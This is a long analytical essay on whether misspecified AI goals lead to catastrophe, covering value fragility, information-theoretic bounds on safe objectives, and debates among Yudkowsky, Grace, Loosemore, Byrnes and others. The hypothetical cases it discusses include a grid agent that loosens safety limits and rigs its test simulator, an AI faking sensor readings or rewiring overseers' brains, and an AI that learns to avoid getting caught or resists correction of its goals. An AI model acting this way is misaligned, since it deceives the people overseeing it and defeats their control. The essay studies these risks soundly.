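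Developers could also penalise a system during training for using more effort than a problem needs. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that this would produce only a superficial fix that would not last as the system became superintelligent. They think a mind can plan more simply and stably by pushing the world in some direction than by pushing only a little and building nothing that pushes harder. They base this on their reading of past research and cite no experiment that tests it. Their stronger point is that a more capable system can achieve more with the same effort, so limiting its effort does not limit its effects.

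### The premise that carries the argument

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to override an AI as a hindrance to whatever goal the AI has. It says that its calculations depend on goal-directedness, and it adds further assumptions, such as the *independence axiom*, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with an equal chance of the same third outcome. The broom's behaviour depends on its pursuing a goal, but a broom that stops as soon as another bucket would do more harm than good is pursuing a goal just as consistently.

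The argument depends most on Bostrom's condition that further effort has no relevant downside for the agent. A strict maximiser stops early if harm to others counts against its objective, while a satisficer may still divert the river if that harm doesn't count. Instrumental convergence doesn't establish this condition, because it explains why an indifferent system would have a use for other people's resources but not why the system would be indifferent.

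## Does a small error in the goal lead to catastrophe?

Developers will try to give AI goals that include people's welfare, and they will probably get those goals partly right. Whether that is good enough depends on *value fragility*, the claim that leaving out or slightly changing one part of human values would make a strongly optimised future nearly worthless.

### Everything except boredom

Yudkowsky made this claim in a January 2009 blog post, *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, by which he meant the wish not to do the same thing over and over. The mind works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks the whole would be worth almost nothing.

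Yudkowsky gave two similar examples. One mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Another mind might value everything people do except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted he was not sure such a mind is possible. He also wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", and claimed only that more than one would.

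Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not get bored, even though trying new things is useful. He thinks most maximisers would explore only until they had found a good option, and would then spend most of their time on the best one. For example, a diner who cared only about taste would try a number of restaurants and then go to the best one every night. He regards the human desire for variety for its own sake as an accident of evolution that other minds need not share.

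He would welcome a future of strange, nonhuman beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks a good future will come about only if something that values it works to create it.

How much harm a missing value does depends on how the parts of value combine. In Neth's example, true utility was the sum of happiness and beauty, and losing all the beauty reduced utility by about a third of the best possible total. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) considers value as a product of factors instead. If any factor is zero, the total is zero, however large the others are. Several small shortfalls can also combine to cause a large loss. If value were the product of ten factors, a future that reached 80% of the best level on each would have only about 11% of the best possible value.

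Yudkowsky's examples show that a small error is catastrophic only if value is something like a product, with its parts multiplied together so that losing one brings the total near zero. Someone who thinks endless repeated bliss would still be worth a good deal is treating value more like a sum, and would see the loss of variety as a pity but not a catastrophe.

### Would other people's values fail the same test?

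Yudkowsky has also made a broader claim about small changes. If somebody had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, he wrote, the value of what an AI created from it would fall off rapidly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who quotes this in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, looked for a formal argument that would support it. The closest he found relies on extremal Goodhart, the failure of a measure outside its usual conditions:

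1. Among the options people normally consider, a slightly wrong goal is correlated with true utility.
2. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger space of options, where the correlation breaks down.
3. A top score in that space therefore reveals nothing about true utility, and the chosen option is on average no better than one picked at random.
4. To people, a random arrangement of matter and energy is worthless.

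Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. The correlation does not always break down. When a proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, for instance, selecting harder for the proxy keeps raising true utility.

The argument also assumes an enormous amount of optimisation. In the scenario Carlsmith describes, one agent becomes far more capable than everyone else and resolves its conflicting motives into a single consistent goal. It then rearranges all the matter and energy it can reach to suit that goal. The argument is much less informative about a world where many agents have to bargain with one another, or where AI systems carry out limited tasks.

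The four steps apply to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or life in a machine that simulated perfect experiences. By the standard of Yudkowsky's examples, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the future. Similarly, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

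Taken far enough, the argument would give people a reason to distrust even their future selves, whose values might change slightly after they read a book or fell in love. Yudkowsky does not hold this view, and Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than a paperclip maker would. But anyone who accepts the argument for AI and rejects it for people has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that people would all come to share the same values if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith points out that this is a convenient empirical claim nobody has yet defended.

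### How much must a safe goal contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) quantify the vague idea of a "slightly wrong" goal by asking how much information about people's values an objective must contain to be safe.

In their model, a designer has a *true reward*, which is true utility on a scale from −1 to 1. The designer gives the agent some information about it, and the agent uses this to form a *proxy reward*. Both rewards are *consequentialist objectives*, meaning they score only outcomes, not how those outcomes came about. The proxy is fixed before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and follows the *policy*, or complete plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

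To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- **Contemporary value** is the best expected true utility of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of the designer's values. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value** is the best expected true utility that results when an agent knows the environment perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's values. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world until nobody could recognise it.

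In the situations they have in mind, the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. A result is catastrophic if its expected true utility is below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. (The threshold must also be at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value.)

On this definition, a catastrophe comes from competence, because an agent that knew nothing would do better. The definition includes milder outcomes than the word "catastrophe" suggests. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so a result only slightly worse than leaving the robot on the floor could count, even if nobody died. The definition also allows for results worse than the primordial value, since an agent that wanted the exact opposite of what people want could do far more harm than one with a random goal.

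Theorem 1 gives the least information about true utility that the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach the safety threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* measures *attainability*. An agent that knows the environment could bring about each outcome with some probability. Averaging that probability over all the environments that are possible as far as the designer knows gives one number per outcome, and *p* is the highest of these. The other factor, *D*, is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. When the primordial value is small, *D* is roughly the threshold multiplied by the number of bits it takes to identify one safe outcome.

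### A million boxes

Marklund and colleagues explain the two factors with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. The set of safe outcomes is random, and so is the set of outcomes the environment makes attainable. The agent picks the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants at least a 50% chance of a safe result. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into a million boxes, of which the agent can open only one. If the designer knew which box, she could find a safe outcome in it and rank it highest. Because she doesn't know, she needs a single ranking that gives a safe result for at least half of the boxes.

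If a ranking contains no information about values, the top outcome in any box has a one in 1,000 chance of being safe. Raising this to 50% takes at least 4 bits of information. The outcomes in one box give no information about those in another, so the designer has to provide 4 bits for each of the million boxes, or 4 million bits (half a megabyte) in total. The table shows how the total changes with other made-up numbers.

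| Share of outcomes that are safe | Bits per box | Total if 1 in a million is attainable | Total if 1 in a billion is attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 9 | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10^100 | 165 | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |

Making safe outcomes far rarer raises the total only moderately, because the bits per box grow with the logarithm of their rarity. Making outcomes 1,000 times harder to attain multiplies the total by 1,000.

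Random behaviour can be safe in this toy world even though very few outcomes are, because Marklund and colleagues assume that a larger share of policies than of outcomes is safe. This assumption might be realistic. The falling robot, for example, can move aimlessly in countless ways, and nearly all of them leave it on the floor.

A person who chooses the better of two answers provides at most one bit. The 300,000 comparisons that Aouad and colleagues used for their largest reward models would therefore provide less than a tenth of the smallest total in the table. But a language model also learns about people's values from the huge amount of human writing it trains on, and even 21 gigabytes is little by comparison. The theorem would rule out a safe objective in practice only if the real totals were much larger than those in the table.

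### An agent that runs the power grid

Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are much larger. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. They take the contemporary value to be the grid as people run it now. An agent that acted at random would do little damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill.

Suppose a very capable agent working on a power grid is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and equipment shuts down to protect itself. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, which a simple count would record as one outage.

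The designers could forbid the agent to change the safety limits. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

An outcome in this example is a complete history of the prompts, data and logs that the agent will see. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one history might take terabytes. Any one history is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need to specify perhaps millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

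This is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the problem. Writing out one exact history takes terabytes, but the theorem requires only enough information to pick out *some* safe history. That would take terabytes only if the safe histories had so little in common that no shorter description covered them. The instruction "keep the lights on and don't tamper with the safety equipment" takes under a hundred bytes, and it might cover a great many safe histories for a system that understood the words as intended.

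### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

Theorem 1 assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Someone who learned that one history of the grid is good would then learn nothing about a history that differed only by one line in a log. If this were true, nobody could learn human values from examples, however many they had. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Similar reasoning has produced wrong predictions before. *IABIED Book Review*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an example from a 2006 textbook. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and almost all of them predict new points badly. Many theorists therefore expected neural networks with millions of parameters to memorise their data without learning any patterns. In practice, large networks usually learn patterns, because training favours some solutions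 over others. The number of bad goals that fit the training data is therefore a poor guide to how often training will produce one. The reviewer was not sure how relevant this is to AI alignment, and found the book's case for pessimism somewhat more convincing than the objections to it.

Theorem 1 also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable. This is doubtful, because people mostly value things their world already contains, such as food and company. A future fairly similar to the present is probably easier to reach than a random one, and more likely to be good.

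Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation. It divides outcomes into groups called *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, but the values of different cells are independent, so an agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not between cells. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a cell. Reaching any outcome in a cell is often easier than reaching a particular one, so the designer may need to provide much less information.

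Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount would still be prohibitive for the power grid. They consider a case in which each policy leads to exactly one outcome and all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable. The agent can then reach either every outcome in a cell or none. A whole cell is therefore no easier to reach than a single outcome, so generalisation does not reduce the total.

The conclusion depends heavily on that supposition, which seems wrong for the most natural cells. The histories in which the grid runs safely for a year, for example, include some with a mild January and others with a storm in March. The agent cannot choose the weather, so it cannot reach most of these histories, but in almost any weather it could reach one of them. If all these histories were equally good, they would form a cell with an attainability close to 1. In the toy case, the minimum information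 required would then fall from 4 million bits to about 4.

Marklund and colleagues could reply that no such cell exists, because histories that all look safe may differ in value, for example if somebody has tampered with the sensors in some of them. Theorem 2 does not settle this, because it takes the cells as given. It also leaves out partial generalisation, where learning that one outcome is good is evidence that similar outcomes are good. Learning from examples normally works this way, and Marklund and colleagues leave most of partial generalisation to future research.

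Another assumption is that the designer has to fix the objective in advance. She needs to provide for a million boxes only because she doesn't know which one will open. If she could wait for the agent to find out, 4 bits might be enough. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that people could give feedback while the agent works, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Either method works only if the agent keeps accepting corrections and people can judge what it shows them.

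Finally, the theorem assumes a perfect maximiser, which knows its environment completely and finds the best possible policy. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that an agent under weaker optimisation pressure can do some good even with a poor proxy. They write that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but in their model an objective causes a catastrophe only if something maximises it. They accept that many AI systems stop learning before people use them and do not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective. They leave open whether such systems might behave as if they did.

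### The missing nose

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the differences between people's values. She describes human values as a region rather than a single point. Even one person might end up with different values depending on how their reflection went. She argues that if an AI's values fell within this region, we should not expect the future to be worse than if other people had shaped it. So an AI that developers cannot align perfectly would not necessarily be a disaster. That depends on whether they can get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is.

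Grace also objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely. A face without a nose doesn't look normal, but that doesn't mean every slight change ruins a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, while an AI system trained on photographs almost never does. A person listing human values from memory might likewise forget boredom. Grace suspects that building an AI from such a list seemed more likely in 2009, before modern machine learning. A system that learned from many examples might instead value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, and she can't think of any difference that small that would be disastrous.

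The example of happiness and beauty partly supports her, since halving the weight on beauty did far less damage than leaving beauty out. But with a different trade-off between happiness and beauty, even a slight error in the weight would have eliminated beauty.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) agrees that an error is harmless if it is small for every possible outcome. Jenner and Treutlein expect a different kind of error, where a goal is almost exactly right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. For example, an AI might take control of the sensors that people rely on and make everything look fine when it is not. If people trained it by rating what they saw, they would give this the highest rating. Grace finds the differences between people's values reassuring, but those differences are not like this error, because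 everybody would object to the deception if they knew about it.

They also think the comparison with faces doesn't prove enough. An image generator produces more examples of something it has seen many times, but nobody has examples of achievements beyond human ability. One way to get such achievements would be to search for whatever a trained model scores highest. When people do this with a program that recognises faces, the highest-scoring image does not look like a face.

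Developers don't normally make pictures of faces by searching for the image a judge scores highest, and a generator set to produce its most typical image can give an ordinary face. But training a language model against a reward model is much more like that kind of search. In OpenAI's gold-model experiment, this training raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, which supports Jenner and Treutlein's claim that learned judges fail under optimisation pressure. But the decline was gradual enough for the researchers to fit a smooth curve to it, and people who noticed such a decline in a real system could stop the training.

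Grace doubts that useful AI systems have to be maximisers. She describes *weak pseudo-agents*, which make a result more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it. For example, a robot that ran on a huge number of if-then rules might tidy a house reliably with no reason to do more. Grace argues that if maximisers do great harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will probably also cause smaller problems for their users, who will then prefer less driven systems. She accepts that the market may still favour systems that are more driven than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the users.

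Jenner and Treutlein reply that a system like this could drive a car, but could not do something that all of humanity has failed to do. They argue that a system that reliably did such a thing would, almost by definition, have to find new and strange ways to do it, and they expect most of these to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Their argument is a good reason to expect unfamiliar plans from systems that do very difficult work, but an unfamiliar plan is not always harmful. For example, a new drug may rely on chemistry that nobody has thought of and still go through ordinary clinical trials.

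### Could better systems correct the error?

A small error does less harm if somebody corrects it before a very powerful system acts on it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI systems could do much of the correcting. The reply calls an AI takeover plausible, but says the book's arguments are compatible with any probability between 10% and 90%.

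The post proposes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if people could give it unlimited power and it would still keep democratic institutions in charge. The author thinks most people would fail. A seemingly kind college friend of the author's, for example, said he would replace everyone alive with a "computronium soup" designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. The author would be much more worried if the first capable AI systems had to pass this test.

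Instead, the author suggests that developers start with an AI they can trust to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They would then ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, ask that system to build a better one, and so on. The author calls this a "basin of instruction following" because a partly aligned system could help build a better aligned one, just as a ball that lands anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom.

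A weaker system might be able to supervise a stronger one in two ways. Many copies of the 12-month system could work together to check one piece of work by the 24-month system. They could also give it problems from historical records, such as forecasting events whose outcomes they have but it hasn't seen.

The author also points out that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow instructions in other languages and in programming. This is evidence that training can carry over to new situations, though only ones where people can check the results.

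Several commenters replied that the plan assumes what it needs to prove, since it has to start with an AI already trustworthy enough to do alignment research. One also supposed that alignment had a 98% chance of surviving each step, which would give it an 82% chance of surviving ten steps but only a 36% chance of surviving fifty. This calculation assumes that errors are never corrected, but the author expects later systems to be better aligned than earlier ones.

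The same commenter argued that more capable systems bring new kinds of problems. For example, a method that stops a model from making up facts may do little to stop it flattering people. In computer security, programmers keep fixing flaws, but new features bring new ones, so the number never gets close to zero. The author replied that more capable systems can also do more of the checking, so each step need not be harder than the one before.

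Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of plan in their book. They argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI until somebody had solved the problem. The post's author thinks that many systems, each able to do a year's research, might be enough. Their work would be much like what they had trained on, so they would not face a sudden and extreme change in their situation.

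Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a system capable of a year of valuable research could probably reason about anything, including why it was following instructions and what it could do if it took power. Its situation might then change just because it had thought of a new option. The author accepts that early systems might secretly work against their developers, but sees no reason to be confident that they will.

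### Does good behaviour carry over?

The main disagreement is whether values that an AI learns in situations people can judge will carry over to situations they cannot. If they do, the remaining errors may be no worse than the differences between people's values, and each generation of AI could help to correct those errors. If they do not, a goal that looks almost perfect in every test could still give its highest score to faked sensor readings, and a stronger optimiser would be more likely to find a way to fake them.

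Theorem 1 does not help decide between these views, because it assumes that nothing carries over. The success of image generators does not settle the question either, because people can see whether a face looks right.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is about extremely powerful beings that do not exist, and that nobody can test it. They are right about its most extreme predictions, but researchers can test part of the disagreement now by training a system using judges who lack some important information, then using that information to check the system's behaviour. If the system usually did what the judges would have wanted had they known the missing information, that would support Grace's view. If it learned to exploit what the judges could not see, and did so more as it became more capable, that would support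 Jenner and Treutlein's.

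## Would an AI that understands human values still destroy them?

An AI that tried to drug everyone into happiness would need to know people well enough to predict their resistance and get around it. Some critics of the catastrophe argument ask how a machine could know all that without knowing that nobody wanted the drugs.

Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, took up an example that Gary Marcus had published in the New Yorker in 2012. A computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore calls this machine the Maverick Nanny. If a person proposed the same plan, he points out, most people would take it as a sign of insanity, so it is odd to attribute it to a superintelligence. His argument has four steps:

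1. A very capable AI knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short.
2. When it announces the drip, its programmers tell it that the plan results from a design error.
3. An AI that ignored such strong evidence of a mistake would probably have ignored evidence on other occasions too.
4. An AI that kept doing this while it was learning could never have become superintelligent.

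Loosemore says that people who believe in the Nanny scenario assume an AI would follow a "doctrine of logical infallibility", treating its own conclusions as beyond question. He thinks they imagine a machine that reasons by formal logic from an explicit goal. He favours designs in which a huge number of weak constraints together settle each decision, as he believes they do in the human brain. He wrote that no logic-based machine yet had general intelligence, whereas about seven billion people did, and he counted them as examples of the design he favours. Today's language models are neural networks, which are closer to that design.

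The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related objection in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). She discusses Stuart Russell's example of a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating the human population. She argues that nothing could have general intelligence without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would temper how a machine pursued its objectives. She also expects a machine's goals to develop along with its intelligence, through living in human society, so that nobody could simply insert them. She admits that she cannot prove this.

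Mitchell has since called Russell's example "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence" in a debate quoted in the LessWrong post *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, which traces the phrase to Loosemore. In another debate, described in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine that burned all the universe's energy on a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have.

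In 2019, Mitchell expected generally intelligent AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". Progress since then has made that forecast look much too slow. In a later Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she recalled an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what the user had meant to type. She still regarded getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts as AI's most important open problem. But progress has also strengthened her objection, because language models now understand most everyday instructions as people intend them. If a programmer asks one how to kill a child process, it explains how to stop a program that another program started.

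### Knowing and caring

Bostrom anticipated this objection in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, his answer is that the AI knows what the programmers meant, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what they meant.

This reply undermines the third step of Loosemore's argument. The programmers' protests are excellent evidence that they wrote down the wrong goal, but not that the drip will fail to achieve that goal. An AI pursuing it can believe everything the programmers tell it and still carry on, without making any mistake about the world, so its behaviour here gives no reason to expect it to make mistakes elsewhere.

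A commenter on Loosemore's essay made the same point with a program that maximises something its programmers labelled B001. They meant B001 to stand for benevolence, but it doesn't quite match what people mean by the word. The AI may work out that its programmers would have preferred B002, but switching to B002 would not increase B001. Loosemore replied that this only restated the view he had already refuted. Another commenter asked whether an AI with a drive to seek the truth would come to care about real benevolence. It would probably learn what benevolence is, but knowing this would not in itself make the AI care about it.

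People can also understand a wish without sharing it. A con artist has to know what the victim hopes for, and understanding it better makes the con more effective. Mitchell is right that intelligence and values develop together in people, but even people who grew up in the same society can end up with quite different values.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason alone can change what somebody wants. An article published by Oxford University Press (2015) applies this dispute to superintelligence. It associates David Hume with the view that a superintelligent agent could have any desires, however much it knew, and Immanuel Kant with the view that rational agents would converge on some of the same values. The article points out that such convergence would apply only to agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be extremely good at getting results without having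 any.

### Could the AI just ask?

Loosemore's better argument is that developers could add code that makes the AI check with its programmers whenever its plans seem to conflict with what they intended. By his account, Yudkowsky agreed that this would be "an extremely good idea" but warned that an AI whose goal was to make the programmers as satisfied as possible with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting would not check before rewiring anyone's brain. He accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction.

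Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to be describing different designs. Yudkowsky's AI has a consequentialist objective, so tampering with the programmers' brains counts as success if it satisfies them. Loosemore's AI follows a rule about what it must do before it acts, and it won't take an action that breaks the rule, whatever the action would achieve. The rule would stop the Nanny if it took priority over the score and the AI recognised brain surgery as something it had to ask about. Loosemore shows that such a design is coherent, but not that an AI would adopt it just because it was intelligent.

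"What the programmers meant" can also be unclear. Bostrom defines perverse instantiation in terms of the programmers' intentions, and Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, asks what "intention" means here. Programmers who ask for smiles have probably never thought about paralysed faces, so in one sense they had no intention about them, though they would obviously reject the idea if somebody suggested it. It is harder to say what they intended about an option they would disagree on, or one they would need years to understand.

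Even if understanding people's values does not make an AI care about them, it may make it easier for developers to give the AI a good goal. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* explains why early writers on alignment overlooked this. They thought an AI's goals had to be in place before it understood anything, because they feared it might suddenly become far more capable while it was learning. Deep neural networks have instead improved fairly predictably, so developers can pause training once a model understands a concept such as human flourishing, and then try to make that concept its goal.

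One example in the post is RLHF, where a limited number of human judgements can teach a language model a wide range of preferences because the model already has the relevant concepts. Another is an AI agent that receives its goals in plain English. But the post warns that nobody knows whether the goals would stay good after further learning or in very different circumstances.

### Motives learned from people

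Bostrom's reply is most convincing if a programmer writes a crude goal and the AI learns about people separately. A language model gets both its knowledge and its behaviour from human text and feedback, so it may have no separate, hidden goal.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, another LessWrong post, describes a debate that began because GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, seemed to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. The post stresses that MIRI researchers had never denied that an AI could understand human values. They disagreed with others about what GPT-4's behaviour implied for the difficulty of alignment.

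In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that alignment carries over to new situations like other things models learn. He adds that this doesn't mean smarter systems will be easy to align. Quintin Pope expects AI systems to resemble humans partly because they train mostly on human writing, according to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

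When an interviewer on the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots should not give people hope, he answered with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and this made them like sex and feel attached to children, but it did not give them the goal of having as many descendants as possible. Many people now understand what evolution selected for and use contraception anyway.

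The analogy rests on a real case, since evolution shaped human minds without giving them the goal it selected for. But evolution could not describe that goal to anyone or inspect anyone's reasons. Developers can train a model on descriptions of the behaviour they want, and correct it when it misunderstands. Their methods may still fail, but the history of contraception is weak evidence of how often they will.

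The same reasoning applies to reward. In training, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the system, and the system need not want that number or even know about it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the possibility of AI that works like the human brain, says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. His brain would reward him for smoking, but he doesn't currently want cigarettes, and he avoids the experience that would make him want them. A trained AI might similarly avoid situations that would change its goals. Developers would welcome this if its goals were good, but it would prevent them from correcting bad ones.

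If reward is not the system's goal, the system will not necessarily pursue a flaw in the reward as far as it can. Overshoot is still possible, because the training process is also an optimiser. In OpenAI's gold-model experiment, the answers eventually got worse, although nothing suggests that the language models wanted high scores.

### Too close a fit or too loose

Byrnes describes a hypothetical AI with two learning processes. One updates its beliefs. For example, someone who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda still wants the same things as before. The other uses rewards to update its desires, as when someone tries a new hobby, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

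The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires match the reward, including the reward's mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI might learn to get approval by kidnapping the families of the people who give it. The obvious remedy is to stop updating the desires before they match the reward so closely. Developers might even pick out the AI's concept of human flourishing, make it a very strong desire and protect it from change.

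Byrnes thinks this leads to a different problem. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, and these may conflict in an unfamiliar situation. For example, an AI that wants to be helpful might be able to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of what people mean by "helpful" but not all of it. A person faced with such a case keeps asking how they feel about it. Byrnes argues that this makes "human flourishing" seem more dependable than it is, because when people apply the phrase to a strange new world, they are asking whether that world seems good to them. An AI without those feelings could rely only on its associations.

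Byrnes also doesn't expect developers to solve the problem by stopping training at the right moment. That would work if an AI learned the intended motive first and the reward's mistakes later. But "don't mislead people" is not obviously simpler to learn than "don't get caught misleading people", and Byrnes expects an AI to learn the latter first, because people react when they notice that something has misled them.

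Byrnes illustrates what might be missing with a story about a supernatural being that offers him a series of buttons, one of which would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens, far beyond the reach of anyone on Earth, and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out, but he wouldn't press it, because he finds the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant. An AI whose reward depended only on what its trainers could observe would have no such reason to refuse. Each time it broke a rule without getting caught, training would reinforce the habit. Byrnes suggests that people learn compassion mainly from others who are physically present, and don't unlearn it when they get away with harming someone who is absent.

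One commenter replied that people have often lacked compassion for suffering in plain view, such as slavery, which almost nobody objected to until the eighteenth century. The commenter thinks that much of morality comes from culture, which an AI can learn from text, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, already uses moral intuitions from its training to reason about fairly unfamiliar cases. Byrnes, who had partly anticipated this argument, thinks chatbots answer moral questions about science fiction well because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He thinks a real test would have to be as unfamiliar to the AI as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

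No current system has faced such a test. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failures from concepts that extend badly, but he calls this a "vibe" without much of a crisp argument. He also says that the distinction between behaviour and desires is clear in the design he imagines but fuzzy for language models trained with human feedback. His dilemma therefore gives reason to doubt that developers can fix an AI's motives just by adjusting how much they train it, but it isn't a forecast of what today's models would do with more power.

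### An AI that follows a moral theory

An AI might care about doing right and still do something most people would consider appalling. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes this argument about total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, measured as pleasure minus suffering. The theory is impartial, so it gives no extra weight to humans or to anyone's own family.

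The essay argues that maximising total wellbeing could mean replacing humanity. If AI systems were sentient, their wellbeing would count as much as anyone's. They might also get far more pleasure than humans from the same amount of energy, and there could be far more of them. Giving them all resources would then maximise total wellbeing, even if that left nothing for people. Philosophers have long discussed a being like this, the *utility monster*, which turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that it should get everything.

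Suppose a unit of resources produces 1 unit of wellbeing when a human uses it and 10 when an AI does. Moving a unit from humans to AI systems always raises total wellbeing by 9, even if it is the last unit humans have, so the total is highest when humans have nothing. The result would be the same if the AI systems were only 1% more efficient. If each extra unit added less to an AI's wellbeing than the one before, the highest total might leave humans a share, but making more AI systems and dividing the resources among them could avoid those diminishing returns.

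This argument holds only if AI systems have feelings. According to the essay, experts take that possibility seriously, but there is no conclusive proof. If the machines that replaced humanity felt nothing, a utilitarian would regard the result as a disaster.

The main concern of the AI Frontiers essay is people who work at AI companies. It cites an estimate by UC Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. The figure does not come from a survey. The essay accepts that perhaps none of the influential employees it discusses would endorse extinction. In its main scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control of society, but utilitarians release powerful AI systems anyway because they expect those systems to govern better. They might think better government justifies some risk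 of extinction.

### How utilitarians might reply

Utilitarians, and others who take the theory seriously, have published several possible answers. AI Frontiers itself reports that Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman described a compromise in which AI systems with a great capacity for wellbeing get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. The human share could still be enormous if the resources included other galaxies. In the made-up example, the compromise would lower total wellbeing by only 0.009%.

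AI Frontiers objects that the compromise still shows what utilitarians put first, and that they would almost certainly choose the AI systems if they had to choose. This is right for an AI that strictly maximised total wellbeing. It would take back the last 0.01%, just as the optimiser in Neth's example gave up the last of the beauty for a tiny gain in happiness. But the compromise makes sense to someone who finds utilitarianism persuasive without being certain of it. If they thought there was even a one in 1,000 chance that human survival mattered as much as everything else combined, keeping the 0.01% would be well worth the loss of wellbeing. This assumes that they can compare value under two different moral theories, which is hard to do.

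MacAskill, who helped to found the effective altruism movement, favours coexisting with AI systems whose values differ from ours. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposed training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI might prefer a guaranteed payment to a small chance of seizing everything. This plan allows for differences in values, so it does not depend on settling whether total utilitarianism is true.

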